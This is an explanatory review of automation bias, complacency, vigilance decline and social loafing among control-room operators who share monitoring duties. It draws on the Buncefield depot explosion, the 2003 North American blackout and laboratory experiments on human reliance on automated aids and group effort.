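# Automation bias and social loafing when several operators share monitoring in a control centre

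## What control-room operators watch, and why the job is shared

In a control room, a small staff runs a large technical system, such as a refinery, a power grid or a group of spacecraft. For most of the day, automatic equipment holds temperatures, levels and flows within set limits, while the staff watch displays and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this work supervisory control. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described a shift from active to supervisory control. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, lists air traffic control, nuclear power and hospital patient monitoring among the fields that depend on this kind of watching.

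Most operators have an automated aid that detects events, raises alarms or recommends actions. Many control centres also have several people watch the same system, on the assumption that they will miss less than one person would. However, people tend to check less when a machine or a colleague is also checking.

### A night shift at a fuel depot

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, took in fuel by pipeline and stored it in tanks until road tankers or other pipelines carried it away. The control-room operators' main job was to fill and empty those tanks. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield* points out that the company called them supervisors, though they did not necessarily supervise people. A gauge in Tank 912 measured the fuel level and sent it to a screen in the control room. Three alarms, set at rising levels, depended on that gauge. A separate high-level switch, set above them,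 should have closed the valves and sounded a final alarm.

*Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (the British safety and environmental regulators), describes what happened next. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005, a delivery of petrol began to flow into Tank 912. The displayed level rose for about eight hours. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. None of the three alarms could sound, because they all relied on that gauge. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. The high-level switch did not work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank roof. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed the vapour cloud and alerted staff.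 The explosion, just after 06:01, injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

The tank overflowed two and a half hours after its level reading went flat. A tank that is filling does not normally hold a constant level, so the operators could in principle have noticed the fault. But they relied on alarms to tell them when a tank needed attention. Checking the levels themselves was also awkward, because the single screen could show only one tank fully at a time and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. Staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the operators had no separate reading of its flow. Shortly before the explosion, that flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A cross-check, which compares what the automation reports with the raw data behind it, would have taken some effort and guesswork.

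The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week, and operators or contractors had dealt with the symptoms. It was rare for the gauge to stick when the switch was not working and the tank was nearly full.

### Why rare signals are hard to watch for

Research on this kind of watching began with radar. During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching their radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that the practical aim was to find the best length of shift for an airborne radar operator.

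*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for the American laboratory Sandia, describes the simple substitute Mackworth built for the radar screen. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face. It moved 0.3 inches every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches, and the volunteers had to press a key each time it did. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, meaning that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch.

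According to MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, the decline is steepest when the signal is brief, rare, faint and simple. Only 2 to 5% of events in a typical laboratory task are signals, and Grier et al. (2003) note that the share may be even lower in real work.

Signal detection theory offers one explanation for why rarity matters so much. It distinguishes between a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from background) and their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting one). Someone who has watched for an hour and seen almost nothing has good reason to dismiss a doubtful signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun that fits this account. Volunteers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged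 from 2 to 36%. Volunteers who were shown more signals reported more of them, but also raised more false alarms. Over time, both correct reports and false alarms tended to drop while overall sensitivity did not change, so people had become more reluctant to report rather than worse at seeing the signals.

Other experiments did find a loss of sensitivity, and researchers have disagreed about this since 1963. A third, simpler possibility is that people stop looking after a while. An observer whose eyes or thoughts have left the display reports neither real signals nor false ones, and this is hard to tell apart from the other two explanations in the data. See favours the view that attention draws on a limited supply, which a demanding watch uses up faster than it recovers, but concedes that no theory yet explains all the results.

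### Does the decline happen at work?

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. Telephone calls and breaks are common in workplaces, so it is unclear whether the decrement occurs outside the laboratory.

There is little direct evidence. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four that had looked for it in real work. A wartime report on radar crews found it, after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 for aircraft, but gave few details of its methods. In another study, baggage screeners who worked 20-minute sessions caught the same share of simulated threats as those who could work for up to an hour and choose their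 own breaks. Norwegian radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, and raised far fewer false alarms. The remaining study mixed simulated aircraft into the live picture at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list it as finding no decrement, but See's fuller account reports one among operators on the midnight to 7 a.m. shift.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then ran a much larger test, following 360 experts as they read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The share of cancers detected did not fall as the experts read mammograms from up to 200 women in a row, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. About one woman in a hundred had cancer, so the signals were rarer than in most laboratory tasks,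 which suggests that rarity alone does not produce the decline in detection.

See disagrees, arguing that more realistic experiments have so far agreed with the traditional ones. In one, thirty ship's officers stood four-hour watches in a simulated bridge. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of each watch than at the start. This is decent evidence that alertness fades, but weaker evidence about missed ships, because the officers' scores came from a separate vigilance test.

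The dispute stems partly from differences in the work. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, and the clock set the pace. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and the reader decides when to rest. Control rooms fall somewhere in between. A flat gauge reading can stay on a display for hours, and operators can stand up and talk, but the process sets the pace and somebody has to work at night. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against applying their result to other kinds of watching. Night-shift staffing should allow for some operators' attention fading after half an hour, without assuming that everyone's will. Researchers are still working out how to study the matter in the field, and *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance.

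Performance can be steady and still imperfect. About 19% of the cancers in the English study came to light only through symptoms in the three years after screening, though some of those may not have been visible at the time of screening. The miss rate, the share of real faults that a person or team fails to detect, is the figure that matters to a control centre, and it can be too high from the start.

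### Three ways to share the watching

Human redundancy means giving two or more people the same check so that one can catch what another misses. The reasoning comes from engineering. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey give the standard example in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*: if one component fails one time in ten, two independent components will both fail only one time in a hundred.

In parallel redundancy, both people watch everything at the same time. In an experiment by Garcia and colleagues (2011), described by See, volunteers watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on a collision course. Pairs separated by a divider, who did not communicate, found on average 25% more of these aircraft than people working alone. However, the experiment tested people monitoring without automation, and in a control room an automated system usually monitors as well.

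In sequential redundancy, one person checks after another, as when a second expert in English breast screening reads the same mammograms as the first. At most of the centres Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied, the second expert could see the first expert's decision, which makes the second opinion less independent than it might seem.

A control room can also divide the work, with one operator looking after incoming fuel, say, and another looking after the tanker bays. This may be sensible, but it provides no redundancy because each tank still has only one watcher. A roster with two names on it doesn't show whether the operators are monitoring the same equipment or different equipment. Research on factory inspection suggests that this difference matters. Drury and colleagues (1986), whose work See summarises, compared five ways of using two inspectors and found that two did better than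 one in every arrangement except the one where each inspected half of the batch.

### What goes wrong, and what only looks like it

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, an operator fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. The Buncefield overflow fits this description, as does part of the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. At 14:14, the alarm system of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped producing new alarms, and the operators did not recognise the failure for about an hour and a half. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the grid's reliability council, lists the alarm failure as a direct contributor to the operators' poor understanding of the grid's condition. In a commission error, an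 operator follows a wrong instruction or alarm from the aid although other information contradicts it. For example, an operator would make this error by cooling a chemical reactor because an aid reported overheating and recommended cooling, even though the temperature reading was normal.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real risk of failure warrants. A few checks may be enough for a gauge that fails once in ten years, but far too few for one that sticks every week. A complacent operator may work for years without consequences, because missed checks do no harm until the automation fails.

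Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, an operator is loafing if they check every tank every ten minutes when alone, but every twenty when a colleague has the same duty. The term doesn't imply laziness, and the operator may well not notice the change.

Operators can also miss an alarm for more ordinary reasons, and most of these were present at Buncefield. The operators worked 12-hour shifts, and with overtime sometimes worked 84 hours in a week. They tried to allow 15 unpaid minutes for handover, and the handover form covered only one of the three pipelines. The Competent Authority found evidence that they were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank. Buncefield is an example of how supervisory control can fail, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure was automation bias, because tired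 and badly informed operators might have missed the flat reading anyway.

Distinguishing these causes requires a comparison. A tired operator misses faults with or without an aid, and does better after sleep. A bored operator does better when the work becomes more varied. When communication is poor, someone has the vital fact but doesn't pass it on. Automation bias should shrink when the same rested person works without the aid, and social loafing should shrink when that person works alone. Investigators can rarely make such comparisons after an accident, but researchers can make them in experiments. Cymek and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned 36 volunteers to monitor a simulated chemical plant either alone or, as they believed, jointly with a partner. They put partitions between the workstations, told the volunteers not to talk, and had them rate their sleepiness before and after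 the task.

Anyone deciding how to staff a control room, including a satellite operations centre (the ground facility whose staff monitor and command spacecraft), has to ask how much a second operator adds when an automated system is already monitoring. That depends on whether the first operator checks more or less carefully once the second is there, and on whether both are waiting for the same alarm.

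## How an automated aid reduces one operator's checking

With an automated aid, an operator who used to search for faults now mostly waits for the aid to report them. In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than a person, but then ask a person to make sure it is working. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate her point in *The ironies of 'human factors'*.

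### From a reliable aid to a missed fault

The process starts with an aid that is usually right. For example, an operator might look after twenty pumps with an alarm system that reports overheating. When an alarm sounds, a pump is nearly always hot, and when none sounds, the pumps are nearly always fine. The operator can also check each pump's temperature history for anything odd. If that takes fifteen seconds a pump, a full round takes five minutes.

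During the five minutes that a round of checks takes, the operator isn't answering the phone, writing the log or preparing the next delivery. Those jobs have deadlines and people complain when they are late, but nobody complains about a skipped round, and a completed one almost always confirms that all is well. So the operator starts checking every four hours instead of every two, and later once a shift. Nothing bad happens until a sensor sticks and a pump overheats without setting off an alarm. The pump's temperature history shows a flat line, but nobody has opened it.

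The operator in this example need not be careless. A check is worth making when the chance of finding an unreported fault, multiplied by the damage the check would prevent, is greater than the cost of the operator's time. Suppose the alarm system misses one fault a year, and the fault takes two hours to do harm. Checking every two hours, day and night, means 4,380 five-minute rounds a year, or 365 hours of work. That time is well spent if the fault would blow up a depot, but not if it would only ruin a cheap seal. In both cases, staff find nothing on almost every round.

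Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that affect how much an operator checks an aid. Each piece of correct advice raises the operator's trust, which reduces the effort put into checking. If checking less has no bad consequences, the habit strengthens. A failure of the aid has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

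### Steady reliability and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the first experimental evidence that this kind of reliance affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

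People whose automated routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected nearly all the failures, whether reliability varied or not. They could evidently see the failures, so the manual tasks they otherwise had to do must have been drawing their attention away.

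The constant condition included routines that were poor throughout, which complicates the explanation based on trust because nobody had good reason to rely on them. People may settle into a pattern of looking when an aid behaves predictably, whether well or badly, and changes in its behaviour may keep prompting them to look again.

The result for monitoring alone does not show that a control room could solve the problem by giving one operator nothing else to do. Mackworth's volunteers had only a clock to watch, and their accuracy still fell. The sessions in the 1993 experiment were also short, and the automation failed far more often than would be acceptable in a control room.

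Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to working conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) by having the automation fail only once in a session. Among people who also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. Each person gives only one yes-or-no result, so the experiment can't show how reliable any individual is. But it does address the objection that people perform badly only because the experimenters have given them an aid that fails unrealistically often.

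### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people miss events just as often without an automated aid. They gave two groups the same events to detect, but only one group had an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these map and gauge events.

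Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss an event or give a wrong instruction, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Any response counted, even the wrong button, so a student who missed an event had apparently not noticed it at all. The group without the aid noticed nearly every event, so the events can't have been hard to see, and the difference between the groups is direct evidence of omission errors.

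Commission errors were common too. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The group without the aid received no instructions, so it has no equivalent figure.

Even so, the aid improved the overall score. The totals below show where it helped and hurt. The middle row is the bottom row minus the top row.

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
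|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it wasn't. At these rates, the aid would stop being worthwhile if it failed on about one event in five, assuming people checked as little as before. They would probably check more if it failed that often.

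A control centre can't judge an aid from the total alone, because it gives every event equal weight. An aid that catches eleven extra minor faults but misses six serious ones would be a bad purchase for a fuel depot. It is important to know whether the aid tends to fail on the dangerous events, as happened at Buncefield, where the alarms failed just when the tank was filling towards its limit.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So people can rely on an aid too much even while underestimating it, and an operator who says the aid isn't perfect may still not be checking. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their performance rather than describing an attitude they had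 before flying.

Students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, and rated the session as equally difficult. This result fits less well with the idea that people move their attention to other work, because any attention freed for the joystick should have improved their tracking. The tracking score may have been too crude to detect a small gain, or the students may have paid less attention overall.

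### Not looking, and looking without seeing

When an aid fails to announce an event, the operator has no reason to look at that moment. Someone will notice the event only if they are already looking at the raw data, out of habit or by luck. A wrong instruction, by contrast, directs the operator to a particular gauge or pump and so gives them an obvious thing to check. A commission error, in which the operator follows the wrong instruction, therefore needs a further explanation. The operator may act without checking, or may check, see the contradiction, and trust the aid over what they saw.

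A second experiment in Skitka's report hints that the two errors differ. Some students learned about both kinds of error before they started. They followed fewer wrong instructions than students with ordinary training (2.59 out of six, against 3.84), but missed just as many unannounced events. Warning people about bad advice may help them when the aid gives advice, but they still won't know when to check for events it hasn't announced.

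Manzey and colleagues studied commission errors with a simulation that recorded every check. Engineering students supervised a remote space capsule's life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something broke, a warning light came on and an aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. To verify it, the student had to click on the relevant tank, flow meter or history graph, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four of these readings were enough to confirm or rule out most diagnoses.

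Over time, the students in the first experiment opened fewer of the readings that were useful without being strictly necessary, but they still opened more than 90% of the necessary ones. Even so, when the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students followed it. Of the 18 who did so, seven had left their checks incomplete. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

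Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer on them than they did when the aid was right, as if they had noticed nothing odd.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped each student's simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not made all the necessary checks. Four had opened all the right readings but could not report them correctly, and three of these four remembered the normal nitrogen flow that the diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower one. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could not give a clear reason.

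Manzey and colleagues compare the four cases to "looking but not seeing", where a person looks at something without attending to it. This is plausible, but four people are not many, and a student could have seen the low flow and then misremembered it. Students rarely overruled the evidence deliberately, but the readings in this task were unambiguous and the students had practised on two earlier days. Overruling might be more common in a plant with noisy sensors, where an operator often has good reason to doubt a reading.

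A control centre that audits its checks can use a log to confirm that an operator opened the right screen before accepting an alarm, but not that they took in what was on it.

### Does checking really fade with good experience?

The second capsule experiment also tested the feedback loops. Some students saw the aid fail at the start, while others saw only correct diagnoses until the last one, which was wrong. The early failure sharply reduced trust, which recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses. But in the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure kept checking more throughout, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings against 92.0% for the others. Across the whole experiment, two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

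The evidence that checking declines gradually with trouble-free experience was weaker. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after twenty correct ones. If checking declined steadily, the second figure should have been higher. The researchers point out that a laboratory has to compress into hours what takes months or years at work, so the decline might still occur over longer periods. On this evidence, though, whether an operator has ever seen the aid fail matters most, and a control centre could find this out for each member of staff.

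There is better evidence that the effort a check takes affects whether people make it. Some faults in the first capsule experiment were so complex that students had to intervene in the system and watch its response to be sure of a diagnosis. Checking was less complete for these faults, mainly among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed it. These students also accepted diagnoses faster than students who had to do some of the repair themselves.

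An earlier study with a similar simulation, by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), found instead that people with the most automated aid spent more time checking. Manzey and colleagues note that the aid in that study always waited for a fixed period before acting, so that the operator could veto the repair. Confirming quickly therefore saved no time. The two results are consistent if people skip checks mostly when that finishes the job sooner, although the differences in time pressure make the earlier study hard to interpret.

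### A shared cause in attention

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately, the first in people monitoring an automatic process and the second in people taking advice from a decision aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that the two effects overlap and that attention is central to both.

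On this account, an operator has limited attention to divide between the raw data and everything else. The division depends jointly on characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation. An operator with several manual tasks and a reliable aid will tend to give the raw data less attention. If the aid then misses a fault, nobody is looking at the data that would reveal it, and the operator makes an omission error. If the aid gives a wrong instruction, the operator may skip the check or check only superficially, then follow it, which is a commission error.

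This explanation fits the near-perfect detection in 1993 when people had nothing else to do, and ten of the eleven errors in the second capsule experiment. It fits Skitka's tracking scores less well, because they showed no sign that the spare attention had gone into the other work. It also does not rule out cases like the eleventh student, who saw the contradiction and still sided with the aid.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It can be reduced, however. Students who had seen the aid fail still made some commission errors, but far fewer than the others did.

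### Is complacency a real explanation?

Some researchers think the word "complacency" does more harm than good. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that people mistake for a scientific explanation. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that such models cannot be disproved, and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for.

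At Buncefield, for example, it would be circular to say that the operators failed to notice the flat reading because they were complacent, if the only evidence of complacency were that failure. That explanation would also draw attention away from the single screen, the long shifts and the gauge that kept sticking.

SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, defines complacency as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger, and notes that the term is still disputed. This definition describes a state of mind and implies some blame, but an operator who has turned their attention to an urgent phone call may be neither self-satisfied nor unaware of danger.

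Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel and to a related paper by defending the concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the system), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each of these through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and that claims about them are falsifiable. The reply answers the general charge against the field, but complacency was not one of the three concepts it defended.

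The experiments make a better case for the concept of complacency. In the 1993 study, steady reliability made a difference when people had other tasks but not when monitoring was their only task, which shows that the claim is open to disproof. The capsule experiments go further, because they record which readings a person opened and compare them with what the task required. This is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's recommendation to study features of performance instead of inferred states of mind.

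Their objection is much stronger against accident reports. To say that someone checked less than the risk warranted, one has to know how often they checked and how often they should have. Experimenters know both because they designed the task. Few accident investigators can reconstruct how often an operator looked at a screen, and even fewer can say how often the operator should have looked. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue more broadly that systems mostly work because people adapt to conditions the designers did not foresee. Dropping a useless check to deal with a real problem is one such adaptation, but to an observer it can look the same as complacency until a situation arises in which the check would have mattered.

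For a control centre, it is therefore more useful to ask how often and why operators open the raw data than whether they are complacent.

### Newer AI advisers

The aids in these experiments followed fixed scripts, whereas a modern AI adviser can read logs, propose a cause and explain its reasoning in fluent prose. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits the older research, but the survey relied on people's accounts of their own effort and did not measure how many errors they missed.

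AI has improved a great deal since that survey, but this may not make monitoring easier. A better aid should reduce the total number of missed faults, since even the mediocre one in Skitka's experiment raised the overall score. But it will fail less often, so fewer operators will have seen it fail, and in the capsule experiment people who hadn't seen a failure were the most likely to accept bad advice. Checking may also take longer. An operator can compare an overheating alarm with a temperature reading in seconds, but could need half an hour to verify an explanation that draws on forty readings and last month's maintenance records. An aid that converses may also come to seem like a colleague, and people have other reasons to check less when a colleague is on duty.

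## How sharing a task reduces each person's effort

The study of how people work in groups began with Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had first studied how horses and oxen worked together (Schimmel and Daniel, *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*). He asked people to pull a rope as hard as they could, alone and in groups, and measured the force. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) report in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* that one person pulled with 63 kg of force, three with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. At full strength, eight people would have pulled with 504 kg, so each contributed about half of what they could do alone.

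Ringelmann attributed this mainly to poor coordination. People pulling on a rope don't all pull at the same moment, and larger groups waste more force. Alone, this explanation would have little bearing on control rooms, where operators don't have to look at a screen in unison.

### Lost effort or poor coordination

In 1974 Ingham and colleagues used a rope-pulling experiment to separate reduced effort from poor coordination. They blindfolded volunteers and let them believe that others were pulling behind them, when the others were only pretending. Because each volunteer was pulling alone, poor coordination could not explain any loss of force. Volunteers still pulled less hard when they thought they had help.

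Latané and colleagues saw a flaw in this. Volunteers had watched the others while waiting their turn, so when they pulled, they knew that anyone not pulling was probably watching. A person who believed he was pulling alone therefore believed he had the largest audience, and may have tried harder to impress it.

Their own experiment kept the audience constant and replaced pulling with shouting. Six men at a time sat in a soundproofed room, wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a shouting crowd, so that nobody could hear himself or anyone else. Before each trial, a voice announced who was to shout. On some trials, one man heard through his headphones that he would shout with one other man or with the whole group, while the others heard that he would shout alone.

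The table gives output per person as a share of what people produced alone, for Ingham's rope-pullers and for the shouters.

| Task and group size | In a real group | Alone, but believing in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Rope-pulling, two people | 91% | 90% |
| Rope-pulling, six people | 78% | 85% |
| Shouting, two people | 66% | 82% |
| Shouting, six people | 36% | 74% |

When pairs pull a rope, reduced effort explains the whole shortfall. Shouting together loses more output to poor coordination, because voices point in different directions and sound waves partly cancel out. Even so, 18 of the 34 percentage points lost in pairs remained when coordination was ruled out, as did 26 of the 64 lost in groups of six. Latané and colleagues attributed about half of the loss to reduced effort, which they named social loafing.

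Most of the drop in effort came with the first added person. Effort fell by 18 points when people believed one other person was shouting with them, and by only another eight when they believed five others were. If monitoring works the same way, most of the loss of effort in a control room occurs when it goes from one operator to two.

Loafing could be worse in monitoring than in shouting, because a fault needs only one person to report it, whereas each person's shouting adds to the total noise. An operator who spots a stuck gauge a minute after a colleague has reported it adds nothing. On the other hand, looking at a screen isn't tiring or embarrassing, as shouting at full volume is, so operators may have less reason to hold back. Loafing also occurs in mental work, though. Latané and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people judging poems and editorials said they put in less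 mental effort when other unidentified judges shared the task.

### When effort seems worth making

A 1993 meta-analysis by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing. On average, people working collectively scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than people working alone, so an average performer in a group would rank at about the 33rd percentile among people working alone. This moderate effect varied a good deal between studies. It was larger when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, when the task seemed to have little value, when people expected their co-workers to do well, and when one person's contribution duplicated another's.

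Two operators watching the same screens meet the last of these conditions, and often the first and third. They are less likely to meet the second, because most operators know that a missed fault can hurt someone.

Karau and Williams explained social loafing with their collective effort model. Under this model, people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their effort to improve their own performance, expect that performance to affect the outcome, and care about the outcome. They have less reason to try if any one of these conditions is only weakly met.

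Suppose an operator monitors twenty pumps with an alarm system that occasionally misses an overheating one. The operator detects 60% of those missed faults by checking the pumps' temperature histories now and then, and 90% by checking them regularly. Regular checking would improve the operator's own detection just as much if a colleague shared the duty.

Sharing the task with a colleague reduces the benefit of an operator's extra care. For an operator working alone, the extra care raises the share of faults caught by 30 percentage points. If a colleague independently catches 95% of faults, the operator's care makes a difference only to the remaining 5%, so the gain falls to 1.5 points even though the rounds take just as long.

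Whether 1.5 points is worth the effort depends partly on how much damage a missed fault would do. Operators also care about personal consequences, such as credit for catching a fault or blame for missing one, and sharing the task weakens these too. If the log records only that the shift found the fault, neither operator gains much from being the one who looked.

After some months of working with a good colleague, an operator may start checking less, not from any calculation but from a sense that the checks rarely turn up anything the colleague hasn't already seen. The colleague may have the same sense. A record of catching 95% of faults is a poor guide to how the colleague will perform on a shared shift if it was earned on solo shifts and the colleague now expects someone else to be looking too. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, treats this as a social dilemma,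 in which the choice that suits each person is bad for the group if everyone makes it. Shepperd uses the term free riding for holding back because others will do enough.

The model is only a rough guide to how hard people try. In a simple version by Latané and colleagues, group members split the reward equally, so a person with one partner gets only half the benefit of trying harder. Yet people who thought they had one partner still shouted at 82% of their solo level. Habit, pride and the experimenter's instructions presumably sustained their effort, and professional operators have at least as much habit, pride and instruction.

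Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less responsible for an outcome because others share the duty. It is one possible cause of loafing, but people can feel fully responsible and still put in less effort than they would alone.

### Brief flashes on a screen

The experiment closest to a control-room watch is in Harkins and Szymanski's *Social Loafing and Group Evaluation* (1989). According to Skitka, people had to detect brief flashes on a computer screen, and those in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. People in groups also thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone.

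The doubling of errors cannot be read as a doubling of the miss rate, because Skitka's account does not separate missed flashes from false alarms. The errors may not have been individual misses at all. In a related task that the same researchers used in 1988, people could keep a running count of the signals (Harkins, 2000, *The potency of the potential for experimenter and self-evaluation in motivating vigilance performance*). If the 1989 errors were errors in such a count, a missed flash and a false alarm could have cancelled out. The error figure also does not show how many flashes all three people missed, which a control centre would need to know.

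Harkins and Szymanski suspected that people loafed because they could not tell whether their group had done well. They gave some groups a standard to compare themselves with, and in those groups the loafing disappeared, both on a task that rewarded accuracy and on one that rewarded quantity.

In the 1988 task, people who could check their own count did as well as people whom the experimenter could evaluate. When Harkins later doubled the number of signals, so that keeping count took more effort, those checking their own count did worse. People seem willing to work to satisfy themselves, but less so when finding out how they did takes more effort.

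Operators usually have less information about their own performance than either group. An operator who finishes a quiet night shift doesn't know whether there were no faults or two that nobody noticed, and so has no score to compare with a standard.

Tiredness may make social loafing worse. In *Social loafing under fatigue* (1998), male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. Performance fell over time, and it fell further for those working as a group than for those working individually. In a second experiment everyone worked in groups, and the decline was smaller when the researchers made each member's results public. A night shift is shorter than 20 hours, but it is also when a centre might most want a second person monitoring.

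### When company improves performance

The presence of other people can also improve someone's performance, an effect known as social facilitation. In 1898 Norman Triplett found that children turned a fishing reel faster against a competitor than alone. Later experiments gave less consistent results, and in 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response comes most readily. That response is usually right on a simple or well-practised task, so performance improves, but it is often wrong on an unfamiliar or complicated one, so performance gets worse.

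The experiments that found facilitation differed from those that found loafing, so the results need not conflict. Triplett's children each had their own reel, and anyone could see who was slower. Latané and colleagues combined the shouters' noise into one total. They also kept the same number of people in the room on every trial, so the mere presence of others can't explain why each person's output fell as the shouting groups grew.

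Klinger (1969), in *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance*, tested how another person's presence affects people keeping watch. Forty-eight male students each watched a flashing light for 50 minutes and pressed a switch when a flash seemed brighter than the rest. Twenty of the flashes were brighter. Each student did this once alone and once beside another student, and the two could see each other but not each other's lights. For half of the students, a buzzer sounded behind anyone who missed a brighter flash, so a partner could hear it too.

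With the buzzers, students missed an average of 2.5 signals alone and 1.4 with a partner. Without them, they missed 4.5 alone and 4.3 with a partner. A partner seems to have helped only when the partner could find out about the misses. However, the contrast between the two conditions was not quite statistically significant, and the buzzers also helped people working alone by giving them feedback on their performance.

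Other studies support this. Klinger cites experiments by Bergum and Lehr in which military personnel did better on watch when superior officers monitored them, but not when they worked in pairs with peers. Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, gave 132 people a 24-minute monitoring task and found that performance improved significantly when an observer was evaluating them, but not when the observer was merely present. The clearest improvement was a reduction in false alarms, however, and misses are usually more dangerous in a control centre.

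In most control rooms, a colleague has no way of knowing what an operator has overlooked, so the colleague's presence alone is unlikely to make the operator more attentive.

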